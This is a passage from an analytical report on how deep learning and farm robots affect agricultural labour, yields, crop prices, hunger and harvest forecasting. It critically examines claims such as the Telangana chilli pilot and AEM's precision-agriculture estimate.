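Most of the evidence on farm robots comes from single tasks. The weeding trials and dairy surveys measured how much labour a machine saves on one job, but they did not track whether the weeders and milkers got other work on the farm, moved to another farm or lost income. A direct test of how robots affect workers would follow hours and pay in places where growers bought robots and in similar places where they did not.

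Robots also change which skills a farm pays for. A laser weeder needs an operator to drive the tractor, watch the screen and notice when the laser is hitting the crop instead of the weeds. Whether the operator earns more depends partly on how the employer classifies the job. The 2025 H-2A rule sets a guest worker's minimum wage according to the occupation in which they spend most of their time. A guest worker who hoes for 25 hours a week and supervises a robot for 15 would still be covered by the minimum wage for field labourers.

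Workers paid by the piece could earn less even if they keep their jobs. Suppose an apple picker earns $30 a bin and fills one in an hour and a half, or $20 an hour. A robot that goes first takes the apples that are easiest to see and reach. If each bin of the remaining apples takes 25 per cent longer to fill, the picker earns $16 an hour at the same piece rate. The grower would have to raise the rate to $37.50 a bin to keep the picker's hourly earnings at $20, and a budget for a robot should include that cost.

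Machines can make farm work safer by sparing people long days of stooping, but they can also add risks. An expensive robot pays best when it runs for many hours, as Braga's 18-hour days show, so somebody may have to work nights. Driverless tractors also pose a risk to workers on foot, which has held up a change to California's rule.

### Why cheap labour keeps robots out

Farming employs more than half of workers in low-income countries and about 3 per cent in rich ones. If robots cut farm hours by 12 per cent, a country where 55 per cent of people farm would lose nearly 7 per cent of its working hours, while a rich country would lose less than half of 1 per cent. The same robots could therefore do far more harm in a poor country, unless factories and services were hiring.

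Low wages make it unlikely that machines will soon replace farm workers in poor countries. The World Bank notes that garment makers in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Viet Nam seldom use automated cutting and sewing machines, which have existed for decades, because local workers cost less. Field robots are even less competitive. Braga's laser weeder costs $10 for each hour of labour it replaces, or about $80 for an eight-hour day, while a day's field work in much of South Asia and Africa costs a few dollars. The World Bank adds that companies in rich countries design machines to save expensive labour, although poor countries are usually shorter of skills than of labour.

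Spraying drones are a partial exception, because one drone can serve many small plots. India's government approved the Namo Drone Didi scheme in 2023 to equip 15,000 women's groups with drones that they can hire out to farmers. These drones can follow a satellite-guided route and spray evenly without deep learning.

Suppose a labourer with a tank on their back takes four hours to spray an acre and earns $2, while two people with a drone take 15 minutes and charge $5. The drone cuts total labour from four hours to half an hour, but the farmer pays $3 more. Hiring the drone makes sense if labourers are busy when a pest arrives, if it saves at least $3 of chemicals, or if the farmer would otherwise do the spraying and wants to avoid exposure to the chemicals. Hire services in low-wage areas may therefore have to sell speed and safety more than savings on wages.

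Whether people gain or lose depends on whose work the machine replaces. A family that sprays or weeds its own plot gains time for other work, school or rest. A landless labourer who weeds for wages loses income and has no crop that benefits. Women do much of the hand weeding in many countries, so they could bear a large share of the loss. Job counts would understate the loss, because casual labourers may still find work but for fewer days.

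### What the World Bank's estimate leaves out

The World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk of automation in developing countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. A further 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries could become more productive with its help. Farming is a major reason why fewer jobs are at risk in developing countries. Researchers make such estimates by splitting each occupation into tasks and asking people or language models which of them AI could do. Clerical jobs score high because they consist largely of reading and writing, while farm tasks such as hoeing, transplanting and milking score low.

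The 4.5 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how many farm workers machines might replace. It covers generative AI, while camera sprayers, laser weeders and picking robots mostly use other kinds of deep learning. The World Bank itself warns that such scores measure what AI could do, not what employers use it for, and that they cover only today's tasks. Its survey of how firms use AI covers manufacturing, construction and services, but not farms.

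The World Bank considers a scenario in which AI learns to do routine physical work. More than half of all jobs in low- and middle-income countries, including many in farming, would then be exposed to AI by 2035, compared with 25 per cent if progress is moderate. Exposed jobs include those that AI would help people to do, so this is not a forecast that half of all jobs will disappear.

In the World Bank's scenarios, the speed of AI adoption matters more than the speed of technical progress. Rapid adoption would raise use in these countries nearly twentyfold by 2035, while rapid technical progress would raise exposure about fourfold. But the adoption figure is the share of people who use AI at all, which requires only a phone. For farms to adopt a weeding robot, it would also have to cost less than the workers it replaces.

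## How much do yields rise, and who keeps the gain?

Where researchers have compared farmers with and without a tool, yields have usually risen by a few per cent or not at all. The gains of 20 or 30 per cent claimed in government plans and company announcements come from pilots that changed several things at once. Farmers may not keep even a real gain. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a yield gain that most farms share lowers the price, sometimes by enough to leave farmers with less money than before.

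### Three ways to get more from a field

The best yield a field can produce depends on the crop variety, the soil and the climate, and most fields fall short of it. If a field could produce 6 tonnes of wheat per hectare with the best variety and management, but the farmer harvests 4, the yield gap is 2 tonnes per hectare. Breeding a better variety might raise the potential yield to 6.3 tonnes, while good advice on when to sow might raise the actual harvest to 4.3. A camera sprayer might halve herbicide use without changing the harvest.

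Comparing countries' average yields exaggerates how much advice can raise them. *Reimagining Agriculture* (2025), a plan from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, compares India's wheat yield of 3.52 tonnes a hectare with 5.8 in China and 7 in Egypt. But India's wheat season is shorter and ends in heat, which lowers the highest yield farmers could reach even with an app's advice.

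| Tool | Main effect | Evidence on yield |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in plant breeding | Raises the best attainable yield | No separate estimate |
| Phone advice, disease apps, monsoon forecasts | Closes the yield gap, often by preventing losses | 1.7% more rice per unit of land in Odisha, from recorded messages |
| Camera-guided sprayers | Same crop with less herbicide | About 2 bushels an acre in Deere-funded soybean trials |
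| Laser weeders, driverless tractors | Same crop with less labour | Few measurements |
| Fruit-picking robots | Same crop with less labour | Slightly less fruit fit to sell fresh |
| Milking robots | Less labour, and often more milk | More milk per cow on farms with robots, though other differences between farms may explain some of it |

Precision Development puts the gains in the Odisha advice trial at 4.1 per cent for total harvest and 1.7 per cent for yield. If both averages are right, farmers with the service harvested about 2.4 per cent more land, either because they planted more or because they abandoned less land after floods.

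### Why better seeds take years to arrive

A breeder crosses two good plants, grows thousands of offspring with different mixes of their genes, and keeps the best. Deep learning speeds up two slow parts of this work. Some networks count ears or score disease in drone photographs of trial plots, which people otherwise do by walking the plots. Others predict from a seedling's DNA how much the plant will yield, so the breeder can choose the next parents without waiting for a field trial. The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Transformation* (2025) lists faster seed research and better breeding among 60 uses of AI in farming and food.

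Breeders estimate their progress with a standard formula:

*yearly gain = i × r × σ ÷ L*

Here *i* measures how strictly the breeder selects (about 1.75 when keeping the best tenth), *r* is the accuracy of the selection from 0 to 1, *σ* is the spread in genetic quality among the plants, and *L* is the number of years between rounds of crossing. Suppose *σ* is 4 per cent of yield. Field trials with an accuracy of 0.8 and a seven-year cycle would then raise yields by 0.8 per cent a year. DNA predictions might have an accuracy of only 0.5, but if they cut the cycle to three years, the gain would rise to about 1.2 per cent a year.

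A better network that raised the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.55 would add only about another 0.1 points. Most of the benefit comes from the shorter breeding cycle, which breeders were already getting from simpler statistical methods. Neural networks have often predicted no better than those methods on the modest datasets most breeders have.

Farmers benefit from a new variety only when they can buy its seed. After the final cross, breeders need several seasons to produce plants that breed true and test them in many places. Seed companies then multiply the stock. A hectare of wheat takes about 150 kilograms of seed and might return 5 tonnes, so each harvest multiplies the seed about 33 times. Starting from 10 kilograms, four harvests give enough for about 79,000 hectares, and a fifth gives enough for 2.6 million. AI cannot make the wheat grow faster, so a cross that a neural network helps to choose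 in 2026 will probably not cover much land before the mid-2030s.

### Where the 30 per cent came from

A widely repeated claim that yields rose by 30 per cent on average comes from a 2016 groundnut pilot in one sub-district of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Microsoft (2017), which ran the pilot with the crop research institute ICRISAT, announced the result. According to ICRISAT's *New Sowing Application Increases Yield by 30%*, the figure is for 175 smallholders who followed the sowing advice.

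Farmers in the area had mostly sown in early June, according to Microsoft, and the app was meant to find a better date. But the ten text messages also covered land preparation, manure, fertiliser, seed treatment, sowing depth, weeding and plant density. A farmer who began treating seed and correcting a nutrient shortage could harvest much more without changing the sowing date.

Farmers who follow ten messages are likely to be more careful than their neighbours. If they would have harvested 24 per cent more than their neighbours without the advice, and the advice raised their harvest by 5 per cent, a comparison of the two groups would show a gain of 30 per cent (1.24 × 1.05 ≈ 1.30).

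A larger pilot of a related tool found a gain about half as large. CGIAR's *An Innovative messaging tool helps South India's groundnut farmers post impressive yields* (2019) reports an average yield gain of 16 per cent, and "up to 50%", among more than 400 farmers in 2017 and 2018. The best case was about three times the average, which is a good reason to ignore most "up to" figures, such as the claim in the World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Agricultural Transformation* that the Virtual Agronomist chatbot has raised yields in Africa by up to 1.9 times.

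### The 7,000 chilli farmers

The 21 per cent figure comes from Saagu Baagu, a project in the Khammam district of Telangana that ran from May 2022 to March 2023. The World Economic Forum's *AI for agriculture* reports that its 7,000 farmers harvested 21 per cent more chilli an acre, used 9 per cent less pesticide and 5 per cent less fertiliser, and sold at prices 8 per cent higher. Their income roughly doubled, rising by more than 66,000 rupees (about $800) an acre. The Forum helped design the project, the Gates Foundation paid for it, and Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat, ran it with three start-ups.

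The World Economic Forum gives no comparison group for these results. Its earlier report on the pilot, *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023), lists yield as a measure of success but gives no yield result. The closest thing to a source is the *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) of Digital Green Trust, Digital Green's Indian arm. It cites "an evaluation in Telangana" that found 234 kilograms more chilli and 61,391 rupees more net income per acre, but doesn't identify the evaluator or what the evaluation compared.

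The reported figures are at least consistent with each other. If 234 kilograms is a gain of 21 per cent, the farmers had been harvesting about 1,100 kilograms an acre. With chilli at about 171 rupees a kilogram, the extra yield, the better price and the cheaper inputs add up to the reported income. About two-thirds of that total comes from the extra yield, so whether the income claim holds depends mainly on the missing comparison.

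The Forum's own report suggests that these farmers started from a poor year. Telangana harvested 328,000 tonnes of chilli from 210,000 acres in 2019–20, or about 1,560 kilograms an acre. In 2021–22, the season before the pilot, an invasive insect called thrips badly damaged chilli crops in the region. If the evaluators compared the same farmers before and after the pilot, some of the 21 per cent gain was probably recovery from that damage.

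The farmers also received far more than AI advice. By March 2023, 17,408 farmers had attended 673 group sessions on pests and diseases, led by trained local people. The start-ups tested soil and issued quality certificates to 3,976 farmers, and Digital Green listed 5,000 farmers on an online market run by one of the start-ups. Neural networks may have helped with the soil tests and the grading, and a WhatsApp chatbot sent advice based on the crop's age. But across all of Digital Green Trust's projects that year, videos accounted for 83 per cent of the farmers reached and chatbots for 1 per cent. Even if the whole gain is real, it mostly shows what intensive help can do for smallholders.

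Some details changed as others repeated the claim. NITI Aayog gives the price gain as 11 per cent instead of 8, and Rural Voice's *WEF outlines AI roadmap to modernize India's agriculture* applies the 9 per cent cut to fertiliser as well as pesticide. All these accounts describe the same single-season pilot, so they add no evidence.

The state government was more cautious about the numbers. Telangana State Technology Services' *Request for Expression of Interest For 'Saagu Baagu' Project 2.0* (2023) calls the results "initial" and promising, and sets out plans to extend the project to 500,000 farmers and five crops. It asks the companies that run the next phase to benchmark and evaluate their own results.

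### The equipment makers' 5 per cent

*The Benefits of Precision Ag in the United States* (2025), from the American equipment makers' association AEM, estimates that precision agriculture has raised the country's crop output by 5 per cent and could add another 6 per cent. The consultancy Kearney, which did the analysis, is a member of the association (Wartgow 2025, *AEM's Benefits of Precision Ag Study Captures Policymakers' Attention*). AEM presents the results to policymakers as "hard numbers".

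Kearney's figures come from a model that combines estimates of how many farmers use each tool and how much the tool raises yields on average. If automatic steering raised yields by 4 per cent, for example, and farmers used it on two-thirds of the land, it would add about 2.7 per cent to the national crop. Kearney says it averaged the benefits conservatively, but it didn't compare yields on farms that use the tools with yields on similar farms that don't. Its adoption rates also come partly from a survey of dealers, who estimate how many of their customers use each tool.

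The unrounded estimate is 4.5 per cent. AEM also says the yield gain brings in about $66 an acre on a farm split evenly between maize and soybeans. At the 2024 average yields in the same document, and prices of $4 a bushel for maize and $10 for soybeans, a 5 per cent gain is worth about $29 an acre. Earning $66 would take a gain of about 12 per cent, so the $66 figure may describe a farm with every tool.

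Between 2000 and 2024, average American soybean yields rose from 38.1 to 50.7 bushels an acre and maize yields from 136.9 to 179.3. Even if the 5 per cent figure is right, precision tools account for only about a fifth of that rise. AEM itself puts better seed first among the causes.

The estimate provides almost no evidence about deep learning because it covers steering, section control (which shuts off parts of a planter or sprayer over ground it has already covered), variable-rate spreading, vehicle tracking and irrigation, none of which needs a neural network. The totals exclude targeted spraying, and Kearney puts its adoption at only about 1 per cent in 2025.

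If the gain of 2 bushels an acre in Deere's trials of targeted spraying held on all five million acres that customers covered with See & Spray in 2025, it would add 10 million bushels of soybeans. That is an upper limit, because some of those acres were maize or cotton. American farmers harvested 4.2 to 4.5 billion bushels a year from 2021 to 2025, so the addition would be at most about 0.2 per cent, too little to affect the price. If every soybean field in the country gained 2 bushels an acre, the crop would grow by about 4 per cent and the price would fall.

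### What a larger harvest does to the price

How far the price falls depends on two numbers that economists call elasticities. A demand elasticity of 0.3 means that buyers take 0.3 per cent more when the price falls by 1 per cent. A supply elasticity of 0.4 means that farmers produce 0.4 per cent less. Suppose new tools let farmers produce 5 per cent more at any given price. If *p* is the percentage change in price, supply matches demand when

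*5 + 0.4p = −0.3p, so p = −5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ −7.1*

The price falls by about 7 per cent and output rises by about 2 per cent (0.3 × 7.1), so farm revenue falls by about 5 per cent (0.929 × 1.021 ≈ 0.95).

Staple crops typically have low elasticities over a few years, but buyers and farmers adjust more over longer periods. If both elasticities were twice as high, the price would fall by only 3.6 per cent and revenue by about 1.5 per cent.

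Output rises by 2 per cent rather than 5 because farmers respond to the lower price, for instance by planting about 3 per cent less land. AEM counts both a full 5 per cent of extra output and 11.4 million acres that farmers did not have to cultivate, but these are two ways of describing the same gain, so the country cannot get the full amount of each.

### The treadmill

A fall in revenue need not hurt every farmer equally. In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a treadmill in which the first farmers to adopt each new technology gain, and then crop prices fall for everyone. Suppose a crop sells for $500 an acre and costs $450 to grow, and a new tool adds 5 per cent to the yield for $10 an acre. With the elasticities above, profits change as the tool spreads.

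| Share of land with the tool | Change in price | Profit with the tool | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | $50 |
| A few farms | About 0 | $65 | $50 |
| Half | −3.6% | $46 | $32 |
| Nearly all | −7.1% | $27.50 | $14 |

*Dollars per acre. Assumes that farmers respond to the lower price by planting less land, with the same costs on each acre they still plant.*

The first adopters gain $15 an acre, but by the time half the land has the tool, they earn less than they did before anyone had it. Even so, a farmer who gave up the tool at the end would earn $14 instead of $27.50. Farmers who never adopt lose the most, and some will sell or rent out their land, often to a neighbour who adopted early and has the money to expand.

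Small farms are likely to adopt late, because AEM finds that the initial cost of targeted sprayers keeps small and medium-sized farms from buying them. A free tool, such as a monsoon forecast, gives large farms less of a head start.

### Machine makers, landowners and consumers

A tool that only saves inputs affects crop prices much less than one that raises yields, because it adds little to the harvest. Farmers, suppliers and landowners divide the saving. On an average soybean field where herbicide costs $20 an acre, Deere's See & Spray Premium saves $10.78 an acre. Deere's fee takes $2.70 of that (25 per cent), and the more expensive machine and slower driving take another $3.07. The farmer is left with about $5, a little under half.

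Herbicide companies lose the whole $10.78 in sales. AEM expects them to move towards "higher-value chemistries", more expensive products that make sense when the sprayer uses less herbicide. That would return part of the farmer's saving to the chemical companies.

Landowners may then collect much of the farmer's remaining gain through higher rents. If every tenant in a county can make $5 more an acre, they will bid against one another for the fixed supply of land until much of the $5 goes into rent. Tenants farm more than half of American cropland. Rents usually change slowly, so tenants can keep the gain for a few years, and farmers who own their land keep it longer. When a tool lowers the crop price, rents tend to fall too, and landowners share the loss.

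AEM lists farmers, the machinery and chemical industries, and consumers as beneficiaries of targeted spraying, but not landowners. It says consumers may get lower food prices, but does not mention that a lower crop price is a loss to the farmer who sells at it. Shop prices would also fall by a smaller percentage than farm prices. Indian farmers receive as little as 25 per cent of the final selling price, according to the World Economic Forum. At that share, a 7 per cent fall in the farm price would cut the shop price by less than 2 per cent, even if traders passed on all of it.

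### When farmers keep the gain

Farmers gain most when they sell into a market much larger than the area that has the new tool. Suppose one region exports to a world market where buyers have many other suppliers, so it faces a demand elasticity of 5 instead of 0.3. The same 5 per cent shift then lowers the price by only 0.9 per cent, and the region's revenue rises by 3.7 per cent.

Chilli shows what happens when only some of a crop's growers raise their yields. Telangana grows about 17 per cent of India's crop. The 7,000 farmers in the pilot were too few to affect the price, but if every chilli grower in the state really harvested 21 per cent more, India's supply would grow by about 3.5 per cent. With the elasticities from the earlier example, and ignoring exports, the price would fall by about 5 per cent. Telangana's growers would still earn about 15 per cent more, while growers in other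 states would get the lower price for the same harvest as before.

Farmers also keep more of the gain when they own their land, when several companies compete to sell the tool, or when the government guarantees the crop's price. With a guaranteed price, taxpayers may have to pay for the surplus. Competition is limited for many machines, because a farmer with a Deere sprayer can add Deere's cameras far more easily than a rival's.

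Smallholders who eat most of what they grow are also partly protected from falling prices. If a family harvests 100 sacks of rice, eats 67 and sells 33, a 5 per cent larger harvest would let it eat the same amount and sell 38. Even if the price fell by 7 per cent, the family would earn about 7 per cent more cash, while a farm that sells its whole crop would earn about 2 per cent less with the same rise in harvest.

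## Would it mean fewer hungry people?

Deep learning on farms could reduce hunger a little, mainly by helping smallholders in Asia and Africa lose fewer harvests. The most widely used machines work on maize and soybeans in rich countries, where few people go hungry, and much of that crop feeds animals or becomes fuel. War and poverty cause most of today's hunger, and farm tools reduce poverty only a little and do nothing to stop war. Yield forecasts could help relief agencies find failed crops sooner, but relief budgets are shrinking.

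### Who is hungry, and why

About 645 million people, or 7.8 per cent of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, according to WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026). The figure is an estimate, with a range of 608 to 696 million, from the yearly *State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* report by five UN agencies. The share has fallen from 8.6 per cent in 2022.

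The fall in world hunger has come from Asia and Latin America. Raja (2026) reports in *Global hunger stays stubbornly high as Africa becomes new epicentre* that Africa's share of the world's hungry people rose from 28 per cent in 2010 to 48 per cent in 2025.

| Region, 2025 | Hungry people | Share of population | Share who cannot afford a healthy diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 309 million | 20.0% | 67% |
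| Asia | 292 million | 6.0% | 29% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 32 million | 4.8% | 26% |
| Northern America and Europe | Few | Under 2.5% | 7% |

*The last figure in the bottom row also includes Oceania.*

At the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero* (2026), the FAO's chief economist blamed rising hunger in Western Asia mainly on conflict and displacement, and also on high prices, falling currencies and dependence on imported food. The number of hungry people in Africa is still growing, partly because the continent's population grows by about 2.3 per cent a year. The UN agencies expect 510 to 520 million people to be hungry in 2030, slightly more than they projected before this year's war in the Middle East raised energy and fertiliser prices.

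The *Global Report on Food Crises*, a separate yearly count of people who urgently need help, found 266 million in 47 countries and territories in 2025, according to PEER (2026). Two-thirds of them lived in ten of those places. Agencies confirmed famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan. WFP USA's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* attributes these famines mainly to conflict and restrictions on aid.

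### Why a larger harvest may not reach them

People get food by growing it, buying it or receiving it as aid. A larger national harvest helps a hungry family only if it increases the food they get in one of these ways. The economist Amartya Sen made this argument in a 1981 book on famines. He argued that up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 because rice prices had risen much faster than labourers' wages, although the rice supply was only about 5 per cent below the recent average. Some historians think the supply had fallen further, but in both accounts landless people who had to buy their rice suffered most.

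People may be unable to afford enough food even in an ordinary year. A healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 a person a day in 2025, after adjusting for price differences between countries. The international line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, so a person at that line could not afford a healthy diet even by spending everything on food. Food insecurity is also more common in the countryside, where people grow the food, than in cities. About 30 per cent of rural people were moderately or severely food insecure, against 22 per cent of urban people.

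### Lower prices, higher incomes and lost wages

Cheaper food helps people who buy most of what they eat, including the urban poor, landless labourers and the many smallholders who run out of their own grain before the next harvest. It hurts farmers who sell more food than they buy. The 7 per cent fall in farm prices in the earlier example would cut the cost of a healthy diet by only 8 or 9 cents a day, even if the traders, processors and shops that add 70 to 75 per cent of what consumers pay passed on the whole reduction. A family that buys unprocessed grain from a local farmer would save a larger share of its food bill.

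Sellers may not pass the savings on to consumers. Patel (2026), in *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, puts grocery prices at roughly 35 per cent above their pre-pandemic level and says they rise with each shock and never fully come back down. If that is right, consumers will gain less from better farm tools than the price example suggests.

Higher incomes help smallholders directly, but the measured gains are small. The Odisha phone service added at most $13 a year to average rice profits, which is less than a cent a day for each member of a family of five. The 4 per cent larger harvest probably matters more, since families ate most of it. The Telangana forecast trial measured food consumption and found a gain, but its forecast was made without AI. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this year's World Development Report, credits a 38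 per cent rise in wheat yields to a programme in Ethiopia that gave more than 50,000 smallholders fertiliser advice for their own plots. However, the World Bank does not describe a comparison group. Fertiliser advice is also little use to families who cannot afford fertiliser, which is more likely now that prices are rising.

Tools that lower food prices can still leave farm labourers worse off. Suppose a landless labourer works 250 days a year and spends 60 per cent of their wages on food. A 2 per cent fall in food prices is worth 1.2 per cent of their income, or three days' pay. If machines replace more than three days of their work a year, the labourer is worse off. Low wages keep most robots out of poor countries for now, but a weeding robot in California can still reduce the money a migrant worker there sends home.

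### Steadier harvests

A tool that prevents bad harvests can reduce hunger more than one that raises every harvest, even if both raise the average by the same amount. Suppose a family needs 67 sacks of rice a year and harvests 120 in three years out of four and 40 in the fourth. Its average harvest is 100 sacks, but the fourth harvest is 27 sacks short of what it needs.

| Tool | Good year | Bad year | Average | Shortage in a bad year |
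|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 40 | 100 | 27 |
| Adds 4% every year | 124.8 | 41.6 | 104 | 25.4 |
| Helps only in bad years | 120 | 56 | 104 | 11 |

*Sacks of rice. Ignores grain stored from good years.*

Both tools raise the average by 4 sacks, but only one makes much difference to the shortage. The family would also have to buy the missing rice in a year when its neighbours had poor harvests too, so the price would probably be high. Phone advice and monsoon forecasts are designed to prevent losses of this kind. The drop in severe crop losses in the Odisha trial is therefore a more encouraging sign for reducing hunger than the average profit.

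### Where the machines are

See & Spray has covered millions of acres of American row crops. More than a third of American maize goes to ethanol plants, and about as much feeds animals. Animals also eat roughly three-quarters of the world's soybeans. Most people in eastern and southern Africa who live on maize eat white maize grown in the region, while American farmers grow mostly yellow maize.

Hertel, Baldos and Fuglie (2020) built a model in which technology can improve food security in sub-Saharan Africa through the region's own research, technology from abroad, and trade. Camera sprayers in Iowa can help only through trade, by making imports cheaper. Cheaper feed lowers the cost of eggs, milk and meat, which matters because animal foods are the most expensive part of a healthy diet in Africa. But the yield gains measured so far are too small and uncertain to move world prices much. A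 chatbot in Kenya or a monsoon forecast in Bihar reaches hungry regions directly, even when the neural network behind it comes from abroad.

### Forecasting a harvest

Deep learning can also help without raising any yield, by predicting a harvest from satellite pictures, weather records or both before farmers bring it in. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so satellites can measure how green a field is:

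*greenness = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)*

A thick crop scores about 0.8 and bare soil about 0.2. If greenness stops rising halfway through the season, the crop may be short of water.

A useful national forecast can require little more than weather data. In *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting*, Mello, Kumar and Sperandio Nascimento (2026) trained networks on data from 20 seasons of Brazilian soybeans. The inputs were monthly weather from September to February, the year, and a label for each municipality's soil and climate. They predicted each season's yields using networks trained on the other 19. They then averaged the predictions for each municipality into a national figure, giving more weight to municipalities with more soybeans.

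The typical error is

*relative error = √(average of the squared errors) ÷ average yield*

The best network's error was 5.3 per cent, or 149 kilograms a hectare. A simpler statistical model with the same inputs had an error of 7.9 per cent. Using the average of the previous five harvests as the forecast gave an error of 10.0 per cent, or 285 kilograms a hectare.

That five-year average is an easy baseline to beat. Brazil's yields have been rising, so an average of past harvests is usually too low, by a mean of 152 kilograms a hectare over the 20 seasons. Removing this bias cuts the baseline's error from 285 to about 241 kilograms a hectare (√(285² − 152²)). The table compares the network with both versions of the baseline as the season goes on.

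| Weather known up to the end of | Network's error, kg/ha | Compared with the five-year average | Compared with the average after removing its bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 251 | 13% lower | 4% higher |
| October | 278 | 3% lower | 15% higher |
| November | 219 | 24% lower | 9% lower |
| December | 220 | 23% lower | 9% lower |
| January | 173 | 40% lower | 28% lower |
| February | 146 | 49% lower | 39% lower |

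*The last column is calculated from the study's figures.*

The forecast therefore adds little before November and becomes much better in January, when some Brazilian farmers have already started harvesting. The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting, because the network could learn from seasons after the one it was predicting.

Local forecasts were worse. The typical error was 145 kilograms a hectare in Mato Grosso, the largest producer, and 535 kilograms, about 19 per cent of the national average yield, in Piauí in the north-east. Forecasting would be harder still in many African countries, because they have shorter yield records to train on and farmers often grow several crops in one small field.

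### Trade and insurance

Brazil harvested about 140 million tonnes of soybeans in 2020–21. A 10 per cent forecast error on a crop that size is 14 million tonnes, and a 5.3 per cent error is a little over 7 million. A government that depends on imports can buy before prices rise if it learns early of a poor harvest, but a trading company with the same forecast can probably buy faster. Importing countries are more likely to benefit if the forecasts are free and public.

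Crop insurance needs accurate estimates for small areas. Suppose a policy pays when the estimated yield in a district is at least 20 per cent below normal, and the true loss is 30 per cent. If the typical error is 5.3 per cent, farmers will wrongly go unpaid about 3 per cent of the time. If it is 19 per cent, as in Piauí, they will go unpaid about 30 per cent of the time. In the typical Brazilian municipality, the network's predictions explained only about 40 per cent of the variation in yields between years, and some of that was the long-term rise in yields. An insurer could use forecasts like these to decide where to send inspectors first, but they are not yet accurate enough to replace inspections.

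### Does an earlier warning bring earlier help?

Famine warnings combine information about crops, food prices, child malnutrition and displacement. Analysts from several organisations then place each area in one of five phases, the worst being catastrophe or famine. One source of crop information is ASAP, a European Commission system that tracks drought and other threats to crops in near real time. It mainly compares rainfall and plant greenness with past years, which does not require deep learning.

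Better yield forecasts would be most useful where data are missing. Agencies produced reliable figures for only 47 of the 65 countries and territories selected for the latest food crises report, because of funding cuts and lack of access to war zones. The main UN hunger report, Knowledge4Policy's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), has no food insecurity estimates for Somalia or Syria, and none for Sudan after 2018. Satellites can monitor fields in places too dangerous for interviewers, but their images don't show whether a family has money or whether an army is blocking the road to the market.

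Warnings alone can fail to prevent famine. Forecasters warned of a crisis in Somalia from late 2010, but large-scale aid arrived only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. About 260,000 people died. Help came earlier in Bangladesh in 2020, when the UN had set aside money in advance and released it once a flood forecast passed an agreed threshold. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that families who received cash were about a third less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. The comparison was not randomised, and the forecast did not depend on deep learning. Still, the case suggests that a forecast brings earlier help when the money is already in place.

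Humanitarian and development funding for food has fallen back to levels last seen nearly a decade ago, according to UN Geneva (2026). Torero said that development aid to Africa fell by about a quarter in 2025. Action Against Hunger told Nutrition Insight (*Global hunger eases but healthy diet costs stall women’s and children’s nutrition*, 2026) that funding cuts had forced it to reduce its staff by more than 60 per cent and scale back over 40 per cent of its nutrition sites. More accurate forecasts are of little use to an agency that has run out of food to send.

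### What the simulations assume

No simulation has yet isolated the effect of deep learning on hunger. The closest studies model farm technology in general. They usually start with a crop model, which estimates how much a technology would raise yields in each place. An economic model then estimates how farmers, traders and consumers would respond, and uses the extra food per person to calculate the number of hungry people.

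The best-known example is a 2014 IFPRI study. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Agricultural technologies could increase global yields by two third* (2014), it examined 11 technologies and practices for maize, rice and wheat, and found they could raise yields by two-thirds and halve food prices by 2050. Those are best cases, and they depend partly on irrigation and new varieties. IFPRI's estimate for precision agriculture alone was much smaller, at about 8 per cent fewer food-insecure people in developing countries. Much of precision agriculture doesn't need deep learning, so even that figure would overstate deep learning's contribution.

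The most important assumption is how many farmers adopt the technology. If half as many do, the extra harvest is roughly half as large, and hunger falls by less. *Strategic Modeling for Future Agriculture in Asia* (2025), published by the APO, an organisation of Asian governments, found that population, incomes and the adoption of technology often affect farming more than climate change does in the long run. It projected that economic growth, international cooperation and better technology could bring Indonesia, Laos and Iran closer to ending hunger. These results are reasonable for countries at peace, but they are of little use for predicting hunger in Sudan, because a long-run model cannot easily include a war that closes a port.

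### The World Bank and its critics

In November 2025 the World Bank said that AI could help smallholders, who grow a third of the world's food, if governments and companies invested in infrastructure, skills and oversight. In its 2026 report, the Bank bases its case on cost. Advice in person can cost $30 to $35 a farmer each year, while recorded phone messages can cost as little as $0.15. The Bank also says the remaining question is whether institutions will invest enough, not whether generative AI can give smallholders the right advice. That is premature, because there are no results yet from the main trials of farm chatbots. In the same report, the Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in rich ones if use stays at present levels.

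Critics doubt that smallholders will get much of the benefit. IFPRI (2026) reports that speakers at a session of India's AI summit objected to "participation washing", in which companies claim to involve farmers but mainly use their fields to collect training data and test products. Meziani, Radjef and colleagues write in *Will the development of smart agriculture improve food safety in international markets?* that poorer countries with less digital farming may find it harder to compete and to meet food safety standards abroad. IPES-Food, a panel of food system experts, points to corporate concentration and dependence on imports, and in *Global hunger remains stubbornly high as another food price crisis looms* (2026) it calls today's hunger "a failure of political choices".

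The critics are right about machines. Large American farms are far more likely than small ones to use precision tools, and early adopters gain at the expense of farmers who adopt late or never. The critics' case is weaker for free public services such as India's monsoon forecasts, which went to tens of millions of farmers who didn't have to buy anything. Brazil's experience supports the panel's view that policy matters more than farm technology. The country cut hunger sharply with cash transfers, free school meals and public purchases from family farms, none of which depends on AI.

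### When millions rely on the same system

Ordinary farming mistakes largely cancel out across a country, because one farmer sows too early while another sows too late. Mistakes from a shared system do not. For *n* farms, the typical error in the average harvest is

*error in the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)*

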